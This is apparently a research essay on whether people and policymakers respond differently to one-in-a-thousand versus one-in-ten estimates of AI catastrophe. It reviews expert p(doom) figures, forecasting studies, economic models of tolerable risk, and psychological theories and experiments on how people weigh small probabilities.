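# Do Policymakers and the Public Distinguish Small from Large Probabilities of AI Catastrophe?

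## What it means to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-ten risk

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who work in AI share these figures in interviews and online, and the figures vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put his at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, considers the probability effectively zero. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*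 (2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

If voters and officials who hear "one in a thousand" end up with the same worries and policies as those who hear "one in ten", then the experts' disagreement over the number hardly matters outside their own circle. Experiments and surveys can test whether this happens. But responding to both numbers in the same way is sometimes a mistake and sometimes sensible, so we first need to distinguish those cases.

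### A 250-fold disagreement

Informed people hold views at both ends of this range. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to give a probability above 10%.

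Sceptics and concerned participants both forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. The median forecast began at 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. After eight weeks of reading, forum threads and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

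The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how far apart experts generally are. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, about an eightfold difference. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. A listener could therefore realistically encounter both one in a thousand and one in ten, though two typical experts would differ by less.

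The participants could summarise each other's views well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments does not explain the gap either. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after a cleverer one arrived. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

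### Figures that do not measure the same thing

A p(doom) estimate is incomplete without a specified outcome and date. The adversarial collaboration shows how much these details matter, because the same 22 people answered several versions of the question.

| Outcome and date | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 (initial forecasts) | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
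| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The harms in the last row include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Both groups thought at least one of these fairly likely, but the concerned participants expected it this century, while the sceptics spread the risk over the next ten centuries. A 250-fold disagreement can therefore almost disappear when a question asks for p(doom) without giving a date or defining doom precisely.

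Public estimates are seldom that careful. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also gives figures from two other researchers: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, with no date attached, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three by how worried they are would be a mistake, because their figures don't share a deadline or conditions. The much-quoted 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such an outcome might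 leave most people alive. The 2023 survey of researchers asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and set no deadline.

The word "catastrophic" can also refer to much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, it covers harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale within five years. A newspaper could report both their answer and Hubinger's as "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe", even though the death tolls would differ by a factor of about eight thousand.

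Estimates also depend on the date by which the catastrophe would happen. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI forecasting systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, a tenfold increase in the upper limit. Estimates depend on their assumptions as well. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the estimate into steps: AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task must arrive, it must take over the key decisions, and its goals must either conflict with human welfare from the start or drift away later. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance ends up with a p(doom) of 19%. If the same person assumes that such AI will arrive, the estimate rises to 37.5%.

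Even writers who criticize imprecise risk estimates sometimes misstate the period or outcome that an estimate covers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that imprecise terms explain part of the experts' disagreement, but then describes the concerned group's 25% as a probability of extinction, though the question also covered collapse.

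Lohn's deeper complaint is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. If three faces of a die are visible, one starred and two blank, and the other three are hidden, a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the evidence guarantees only one starred face in six, and as many as four in six could have stars. Similarly, a 25% estimate could come from a person who has solid evidence on both sides, or from one who has hardly any and thinks the little there is points three to one against disaster. A policymaker who is equally unmoved by 0.1% and 25% may be reacting to the thin evidence behind both. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

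### Three standards for a response

"Distinguishing" the two probabilities could mean at least three things, which set very different standards. The lowest standard is ordinal sensitivity, which requires only that a person respond more strongly to the larger probability than to the smaller one, by any amount. Someone who rates their worry at 5 out of 10 for a one-in-a-thousand risk and at 6 for a one-in-ten risk meets this standard.

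Proportional sensitivity is a much stricter standard. It means giving a risk that is a hundred times larger a hundred times as much weight, because the expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. By the same arithmetic, a cut of ten percentage points would save over 800 million lives in expectation.

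The remaining standard is whether a person's decision changes when the probability crosses the level at which a policy becomes worth adopting. Someone who meets this standard may act identically across a huge range of probabilities and then switch. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". As an experienced forecaster, the sceptic almost certainly understood the difference between 1% and 25% but thought it didn't affect what governments should do.

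### When the same answer to both is right

Some invented numbers make this precise. Suppose society values a catastrophe at a loss of 1,000 units, and a policy removes one tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. The benefit of the policy is then

probability × 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 × probability,

which comes to 0.1 units at a probability of 0.001 and 10 units at a probability of 0.1. The policy breaks even when the probability equals its cost divided by 100.

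| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | If the risk is 0.001 | If the risk is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 units | 0.0005 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1 unit | 0.01 | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 20 units | 0.2 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

Only responses to the policy that costs 1 unit can show how people use the probability. Someone who supports a cheap reporting rule and opposes a very expensive ban at both probabilities may have weighed costs against benefits correctly each time. A fair test needs a policy whose break-even probability lies between the two estimates, which in this example means a cost between 0.1 and 10 units. Regulators of some other hazards set a threshold of this kind in advance, as a numerical limit.

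Such a test is harder to build than the table suggests, because the experimenter sets the policy's cost but the respondent decides how bad the catastrophe is. A respondent who values the catastrophe at a million units instead of a thousand should support the 1-unit policy at any probability above one in 100,000, which includes both probabilities in the test. That is not an odd valuation for human extinction. The experimenter also needs to state how the policy changes the risk. If it lowers the risk by a fixed amount, such as from 0.1 to 0.0999 or from 0.001 to 0.0009, it is worth 0.1 units at the thousand-unit valuation, and the starting probability should make no difference.

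People may also not believe the figure they are given. Someone who reads "10%" in a questionnaire, but knows that other experts put the risk at a hundredth of that, might reasonably settle on a number in between. For all these reasons, identical answers to a single yes-or-no question are weak evidence that people neglect probability. Asking for the highest cost each person would accept is more informative, since in the example this should rise from 0.1 units at the lower risk to 10 at the higher.

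### What economic models tolerate

Economists have tried to locate the break-even point for the largest choice of all, whether to build the technology. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent social planner who compares two futures. In one, the economy grows at 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, AI takes over and growth accelerates, perhaps to 30% a year, but with some probability it kills everyone at once and all future welfare is lost. The planner is indifferent when

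tolerable probability = 1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with it, if all goes well).

The extinction risk the planner accepts depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With growth of 30% and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner tolerates a 45% chance of extinction when the risk-aversion parameter is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. (The paper's text mistakenly gives the middle value as 0.0028%; its results show 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) The risk tolerated drops steeply because, when the parameter is above 1, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can make up for more than a small chance of extinction. An earlier model by the economist Chad Jones, from 2024, shows the same pattern.

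Applying the two estimates to these planners gives the same pattern as the worked example. The planner with a value of 1 goes ahead whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and the planner with a value of 2 refuses in both cases. Only the planner with a value of 1.5 builds at 0.1% and stops at 10%, and it refuses in both cases if the discount rate falls to 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner favour values above 1, but they warn that applying such a measure to the survival of humanity is "uncharted territory". Their planner is also an ideal and doesn't show how real people choose. On the narrower question of whether to spend more on AI safety, they conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment.

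### What studies measure

Researchers who test for sensitivity to probability measure four things: whether people understand that one in ten is the larger risk and by how much, how threatening the risk feels to them, which policies they would support, and how much money or effort they would give up. A person can respond to the difference in probability on one measure and not on another. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so a low estimate does not necessarily mean little worry. A high estimate does not necessarily change conduct either. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned figures of about 10–25% while their companies continue developing AI.

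The choice of measure also limits what a study can show. A seven-point worry scale cannot represent a hundredfold difference, so it can show whether people worry more about the larger risk (ordinal sensitivity) but little more. Asking whether people support a policy at a stated cost can show whether they switch from opposition to support at a sensible probability. Testing for proportional sensitivity requires a response that can rise a hundredfold, usually an amount of money, and even then income limits how much respondents can offer.

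Policymakers are also hard to study because they seldom state a probability. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the adversarial collaboration, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is above zero and big enough to matter, but that it is very hard to find anyone there who states the probability they are starting from. A researcher can observe how legislators vote and what they fund, but often has no stated probability to compare with those decisions.

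## Theories of how people weigh small probabilities

Psychologists and economists have several theories of risky choice that can predict how much weight a person would give a probability, even when nobody states one. Their predictions differ greatly on how much more a one-in-ten risk counts than a one-in-a-thousand risk. Prospect theory, the best known, implies that the larger risk counts for roughly six to twenty times as much. Theories built around dread imply that the two feel much the same. If people dismiss small risks outright, the smaller one counts for nothing, so the difference in weight is even greater than the hundredfold difference in probability.

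### Prospect theory's weighting curve

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In prospect theory people multiply each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight depends on the probability but usually differs from it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from people's choices. For a loss with probability p, their formula is

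w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The formula gives a probability of 0.001 a weight of 0.0084 and a probability of 0.1 a weight of 0.170. It implies that people treat one in a thousand as if it were about one in 120, and one in ten as if it were about one in six. The larger risk is a hundred times as likely but gets only about twenty times the weight, so people show ordinal sensitivity without proportional sensitivity. The severity of the catastrophe doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both weights equally.

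Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape of the curve by diminishing sensitivity: a change in probability matters more to people the closer it is to impossibility or certainty. An increase from 0% to 10%, for example, matters more than one from 30% to 40%.

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different curve from assumptions about preferences. He started from a familiar inconsistency. Someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 may also prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. The odds differ by a factor of two in both choices, but at one in a million the factor hardly seems to matter. Prelec's formula is

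w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α bends the curve further away from the true probabilities. With α = 0.65, the two curves compare as follows.

| Probability | Weight on Tversky and Kahneman's curve | Weight on Prelec's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
| Weight at 0.1 ÷ weight at 0.001 | 20 | 6 |

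Prelec did not estimate the 0.65. He plotted the curve with that value next to other researchers' estimates and found them "remarkably close", which is true on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. The weights in the table differ by about 5% at a probability of one in ten, but at one in a thousand one weight is three and a half times the other, a difference that would be invisible on such a graph.

Neither curve is based on data for probabilities near one in a thousand. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. The lowest probability they saw was 1%, and only two of the gambles offered a 1% chance of a loss. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14. Those sure losses are 1.5% and 3.5% of the stakes,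 so they differ by more than a factor of two even at ten times the probability of interest here. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%. They also came close to admitting that the formula fails for very small probabilities, warning that these "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

There is some evidence that the weighting curve keeps its general shape at higher stakes. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) analysed the flood insurance choices of more than 100,000 households and found that their models improved when they allowed households to overweight small probabilities. But in every model they tested, households' choices about a small stake (the deductible) implied different preferences from their choices about a large one (the coverage limit). This makes it hard to be confident that a curve fitted to $200 gambles also describes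 how people weigh the probability of human extinction.

The curves also imply, oddly, that someone who believes a low estimate of the risk could value the same fixed reduction more than someone who believes a high one. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, eliminating a 0.1% risk is worth 0.0084. Cutting a 10% risk to 9.9% saves just as many lives in expectation but is worth only about 0.0010, because the curve is much flatter there. The person who believes the low estimate would therefore value the reduction about eight times as much, or about 34 times as much on Prelec's curve. This only holds if the policy removes the smaller risk completely, which few AI policies could guarantee.

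### Dread and probability neglect

Neither formula includes fear, which is central to Sunstein's (2002) *Probability Neglect*. Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He draws on an idea psychologists call "risk as feelings", which holds that people respond to danger partly by calculating and partly through an immediate emotion such as worry, and that when the two conflict, they often follow the emotion. The emotion is a response to a mental picture of the outcome. A picture of everyone dying is the same whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten, so the dread should be about the same.

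Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often matter, so his theory doesn't predict that people will respond equally to both numbers. He claims only that such differences matter far less than standard theory predicts once emotions are involved. The theory is imprecise because it implies a smaller gap between people's responses for a frightening outcome than for a mild one, without specifying the size of either gap.

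Probability neglect differs from prospect theory in a way that researchers can test. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that nothing in prospect theory suggests that the ratio of the weights would change dramatically with the nature or description of the risk. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the twentyfold ratio is the same for losing $20 as for dying. If neglect is real, the ratio should shrink as the outcome becomes more dreadful.

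Sunstein also discusses insensitivity to probability that doesn't depend on emotion. Risks of 4 in 100,000 and 7 in 100,000 both seem "small", and most people have no feel for the difference. That is plausible, but it's weak evidence about how people treat the two estimates at issue here. Most of Sunstein's examples of this kind involve probabilities below one in a thousand, and a one-in-ten chance of dying probably doesn't seem small to many people.

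It is uncertain whether AI catastrophe arouses enough dread to make people neglect probability. Weber (2006) argues that the intuitive system behind these feelings depends on real-world experience, as when someone comes to fear a food that once made them ill. People have no such experience of an AI catastrophe, so any dread has to come from descriptions and stories. A message that describes the deaths in detail might therefore lead people to neglect probability when a percentage alone would not. Sunstein also expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would lose by taking a precaution. Answers to a question about slowing AI development should then be more sensitive to probability if the question mentions the benefits people would give up.

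Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, in which he thinks people may do well to focus on the worst case. Someone who hears experts give estimates that differ by a factor of 250 could reasonably conclude that AI is such a case. That person would respond the same way to a 0.1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Sunstein would have no grounds for calling this a mistake.

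### Treating a small risk as no risk

Many people ignore small risks altogether rather than overreact to them. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It gives two possible explanations. One is that the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size. The other is that people don't protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold.

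Suppose a person's threshold is 1%. They would give a one-in-a-thousand risk no weight and a one-in-ten risk a weight of 0.1 or more, so the ratio between the weights has no upper limit. The experts' disagreement would then matter more to this person than it should. But this prediction depends on the threshold. If it is one in ten thousand, both risks are above it and the theory adds nothing to the weighting curves, and if it is 20%, the person ignores both risks.

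Some people may dismiss small probabilities while others overweight them. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports an experiment with real money in which bids for insurance averaged close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%. At 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. *Flood insurance demand and probability weighting* (Robinson and Botzen, 2020) reports a survey of 1,041 Dutch homeowners in which those who used a threshold gave low flood probabilities less weight than the others did.

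A split like this makes averages misleading. If six people in ten give a one-in-a-thousand risk no weight and the other four give it a weight of 0.021, the average weight is 0.0084. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives the same figure, although nobody in the group behaves as the curve describes. The median weight is zero, and in a vote the median may matter more than the average. Collier and colleagues' study can't show how common it is to dismiss small risks, because all the households in it had already bought flood insurance.

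*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that people try to maximise expected utility but ignore probabilities below a threshold because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort. If the risk is probably tiny, looking into it isn't worth the trouble. For AI, the effort required is close to unlimited, since even the sceptics and concerned experts who spent weeks on the question together still disagreed widely. A published estimate might reduce the effort, but only for people who trust it.

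However, search costs can't be the whole explanation. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large monetary stakes and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance even when they knew the exact probability. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. Experts' disagreement makes the probability of an AI catastrophe ambiguous, so there is reason to expect people to dismiss it less than a hazard with an equally small but precise probability.

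In fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people also sort risks into categories, but by meaning instead of by a numerical cut-off. According to the theory, people who read a number remember both the exact figure and its gist, roughly what the figure means to them. They prefer to decide with the simplest gist that settles the question, starting with whether there is "some risk" or "no risk". They compare the sizes of the risks only when that distinction doesn't separate the options.

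On this theory, a person who sees only one of the two estimates should react the same way to either, because both mean that there is some risk of extinction. A person who sees them side by side should worry more about the larger one. But if the gist of 0.1% is "practically no risk", the theory makes the same prediction as a threshold. A researcher would therefore have to ask people what the number means to them before predicting how they will react to it.

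People who are good with numbers can also think in gist. The forecaster who called both 1% and 25% "too damn high" had put them in one category and decided on that basis. Reyna and Brainerd hold that people rely more on gist as they gain experience, so an expert's indifference to the exact figure is compatible with the theory.

### Noise and cognitive uncertainty

Small probabilities might also seem larger than they are simply because thinking is noisy. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who estimates how likely an event is by counting how often it appears in memory. Each memory has a small chance d of being misread, so that an episode without the event looks like one with it, or the reverse. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

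P + d − 2dP.

Suppose a person has 1,000 relevant memories and misreads each with a 5% probability. If the event occurred in one of them, the person will also mistakenly count about 50 of the other 999, and so estimate its probability at about 5.1% instead of 0.1%. If it occurred in 100 of them, the estimate will be about 14% instead of 10%. A hundredfold difference has shrunk to less than threefold. The errors are random, and memories with and without the event are equally likely to be misread, but small probabilities are overestimated because there are many more memories without the event.

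Costello and Watts support the model by combining several of people's estimates in ways that should cancel the noise, and the results come close to what probability theory requires. But the model covers estimates that people form from memory, not reactions to a figure they have read, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. Applying the model to one stretches it beyond its purpose. Still, if P is zero, the formula gives an estimate of d, so a person with a 5% error rate would put the chance at 5% from noise alone. This is a reason to be careful with answers of a few per cent when people produce their own p(doom).

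The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have a theory that does apply to stated figures. They call it cognitive uncertainty, meaning a person's awareness that they may not know the best answer or decision. People who feel unsure, on this account, compromise between the answer they worked out and a default somewhere in the middle:

response = λ × considered answer + (1 − λ) × default.

The more confident the person, the closer λ is to 1. Costello and Watts's formula is the special case where the default is 50% and λ is 1 − 2d. A person who gives that default a weight of just 10% therefore treats 0.1% as 5.1% and 10% as 14%, as in the memory example.

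The result depends heavily on the default. If the default were 10%, perhaps because the question listed ten possible outcomes, the same person would treat the two risks as 1.1% and 10%, a ninefold difference. The theory also predicts that people distort high probabilities. With a default of 50%, the same person would treat Yampolskiy's 99.99% as about 95%.

People are less sure of their answers about the chance of human extinction than about almost any other subject, so this theory predicts an especially flat response to p(doom). It also attributes the bend in prospect theory's curve to uncertainty, which implies that people who understand a risk better should have a straighter curve. Tversky and Kahneman's formula doesn't explain why the exponent would change, because the exponent is simply fitted to people's choices.

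### Learning from experience

The gambles that produced the weighting curves all came with written odds. When people instead learn the odds by watching what happens, the bias can reverse. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites work by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and others in which people who learned from feedback gave rare events too little weight.

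This is partly because a person who draws 20 times from a process with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has a 98% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then have no reason to think one possible. At one in ten, the chance of seeing no disaster is only 12%. Experience should therefore widen the perceived gap between the two risks for hazards that people meet repeatedly, much as a threshold does.

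A decade without an AI catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the chance of one by 2100 is 0.1% rather than 10%. Such a decade is about 98.6% likely if the chance is 10%, spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, and about 99.99% likely if it is 0.1%. But if people judge the risk by what they have lived through, they will feel equally safe in both cases, and safer with each uneventful year.

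P(doom) is therefore a described risk for someone who has just read an estimate of it, but closer to an experienced risk for someone who has used AI for years without harm. The same person could overweight a one-in-a-thousand estimate in a survey and ignore it at work the next day. Policymakers who hear a figure once in a briefing and then go months without an incident may do the same.

### Telling the theories apart

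The table gives each theory's prediction for a person who hears one of the two estimates and believes it.

| Theory | Response to 0.1 ÷ response to 0.001 | What should change the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | About 20 on Tversky and Kahneman's curve, 6 on Prelec's | Nothing about the kind of harm |
| Probability neglect | Close to 1 if the outcome arouses strong dread | A less frightening outcome raises it |
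| Threshold dismissal | Unlimited if the threshold lies between the two | Moving the threshold outside that range lowers it |
| Fuzzy-trace theory | 1 if both figures mean "some risk" | Seeing both figures together raises it |
| Cognitive uncertainty | About 3 with a 10% weight on a default of 50% | More confidence raises it |
| Learning from experience | Close to 1 while no catastrophe has occurred | Attending to the stated figure raises it |

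Some of these theories are compatible. Cognitive uncertainty could produce the weighting curve, and dread could flatten it further. Threshold dismissal conflicts with overweighting, because a person can't give a one-in-a-thousand risk both no weight and eight times its proper weight at once. But the two theories can describe different people, or the same person at different times.

A study that tests only 0.001 and 0.1 will struggle to separate these theories. Asking each person about several probabilities in between, such as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, would help a good deal. Under prospect theory and cognitive uncertainty, the response rises smoothly with probability. Under a threshold theory, it stays at zero and then jumps at a point that differs from person to person, so the researcher needs individual answers and not just the average. Repeating the questions with a dull financial loss would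 test for probability neglect, because the response should then be steeper for money than for deaths. But AI catastrophe is both more frightening and less familiar than a financial loss, so a flatter response could equally come from uncertainty. Asking people how sure they are of their answers would help distinguish neglect from uncertainty.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people will be more sensitive to differences in probability when they see the estimates side by side. Sunstein's simpler point that small probabilities are hard to judge in isolation implies the same, so greater sensitivity would not by itself support one explanation over the other.

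Researchers also need to know what people believe after they have heard the figure. Prospect theory was built around gambles with known odds, which people have no reason to doubt. Tversky and Kahneman extended it to events without stated probabilities, and tested it on 156 money managers who chose between bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. But the managers had a long daily record to go on, and there is no such record for a single unrepeatable catastrophe. Someone who is told the risk is 0.1% but believes it is 5%, and acts on that belief, will appear to overweight small probabilities. Asking people for their own estimates would show whether they replaced the stated figure with a different one or accepted it and then overweighted it when deciding how to act.

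## Laboratory experiments on small risks and numeracy

In the laboratory, researchers can vary a probability and measure how much people's responses change. The results depend on what people might lose and how researchers express the probability, and they depend heavily on whether people see one probability or several.

### Electric shocks and lost money

If dread makes people neglect probability, they should respond less to a change in probability when the outcome frightens them. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested this by asking people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Other people imagined some chance of losing $20. Each person saw a single probability and named the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein gives the median answers:

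| Chance of the outcome | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the risk was 99 times as large, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory curve implies a ratio of about 24, which is fairly close to the money result but far from the shock result. People would pay 70% as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a nearly certain one. If people respond to AI catastrophe as they did to the shock, a low estimate would worry them almost as much as a high one.

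Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that when an outcome arouses emotion, people react strongly to the step from impossible to possible and only weakly to further increases in probability. Another of their studies supported this but has since failed to replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When people were certain to get the prize they chose, 35% chose the kiss, and when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this study with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. It didn't repeat the shock study, which is more relevant to a frightening risk.

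Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) provide better evidence in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, because they matched emotional and financial losses for each person. They asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, ranging from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with a stated chance of a side effect, and between pairs of gambles in which the sums they had named replaced the side effects. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever faced a 15% chance of fever in one task and a 15% chance of losing 20 francs in the other. The two tasks should have produced the same choices, but on average the students' choices differed between them 46% of the time.

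When money was at stake, 60% of the students chose as if they multiplied each loss by its probability, and only 5% seemed to avoid the worse loss however unlikely it was. When the losses were drug side effects, those shares were 30% and 45%. In a later study, 96 students had to click on boxes to reveal the probabilities and outcomes. For money, they opened the probabilities and the losses about 5.5 times each per choice. For side effects, they opened both less often, but they still checked the probabilities 4.0 times and the outcomes 4.5 times. Pachur and colleagues also found that a weighting curve, under which people still respond more to a larger risk, explained the drug choices about as well as a rule that ignores probability. Makani et al. (2024) list both this paper and Rottenstreich and Hsee's among six that found worse decisions when outcomes were emotional.

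Real shocks produced a different result. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had 37 people lie in a brain scanner and choose between a stronger but less likely shock to the foot and a weaker but more likely one. The median exponent on Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting curve was 0.685, almost identical to the 0.69 for monetary losses. On this evidence, people weigh the probability of pain just as they weigh the probability of losing money.

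But the experiment by Berns and colleagues was a weak test of dread. The lowest probability was one in six, and participants had sat through 120 trials with possible shocks before they made any choices, so they knew exactly what they were choosing. An AI catastrophe is closer to the imagined shock, since nobody has experienced one. Berns and colleagues also filled in 130 of the 190 possible comparisons by assuming that everyone prefers a weaker and less likely shock, which builds some sensitivity to probability into the estimate.

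Sunstein tested whether vivid wording alone makes people neglect probability. He asked 83 law students, in four groups, how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, students would pay an average of $71 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk and $194 to eliminate a risk ten times as large. When the question described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $133 and $241. The larger risk therefore drew 2.7 times as much as the smaller one with plain wording and 1.8 times as much with vivid wording. Sunstein had predicted this narrower gap, but with only about 20 students in each group, the difference between the ratios was not statistically significant.

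People's feelings may be less sensitive to probability than their choices are. In one study that Sunstein describes, people paid less for investments with worse odds, but their reported worry hardly changed. Pachur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's heart rates before a possible shock were about the same whether its probability was 50% or 100%. A survey that measures only worry about AI could therefore miss a difference that would appear in people's choices.

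### A chemical plant nearby

Probability can also have little effect when the outcome is not especially vivid. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told some people that the risk of a serious accident at a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, others that it was 1 in a million, and others that it was 1 in 10 million. According to Sunstein, the average insurance premium people would pay did not vary among the three groups. Premiums were also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

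Each person saw only one of these figures, and few people know whether 1 in 68,000 is high or low for a chemical plant. Kunreuther and colleagues therefore added comparisons with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, to find out what would help people tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one. They concluded that people need fairly rich information, in particular scenarios with known probabilities that evoke their own feelings of risk. Someone who knows how a dangerous drive feels can then judge whether the plant is safer or more dangerous than the drive.

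This is hard to do for AI. Coin tosses could convey the rough size of the two estimates, since ten heads in a row has a probability of about one in a thousand and three in a row about one in eight, but they don't frighten anyone. A comparison with a familiar danger would evoke fear, but most familiar dangers kill one person or a few at a time, and people might respond to the difference in the number of deaths instead of to the probability.

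### Insurance bids of nothing and far too much

An average can also stay flat because people react in opposite ways, as they did at a 1% risk in McClelland and colleagues' insurance experiment. *High Stakes Decision Making* attributes the bids of zero for insurance to a belief that the loss will "not happen to me", and reports the same pattern in an experiment on product warranties.

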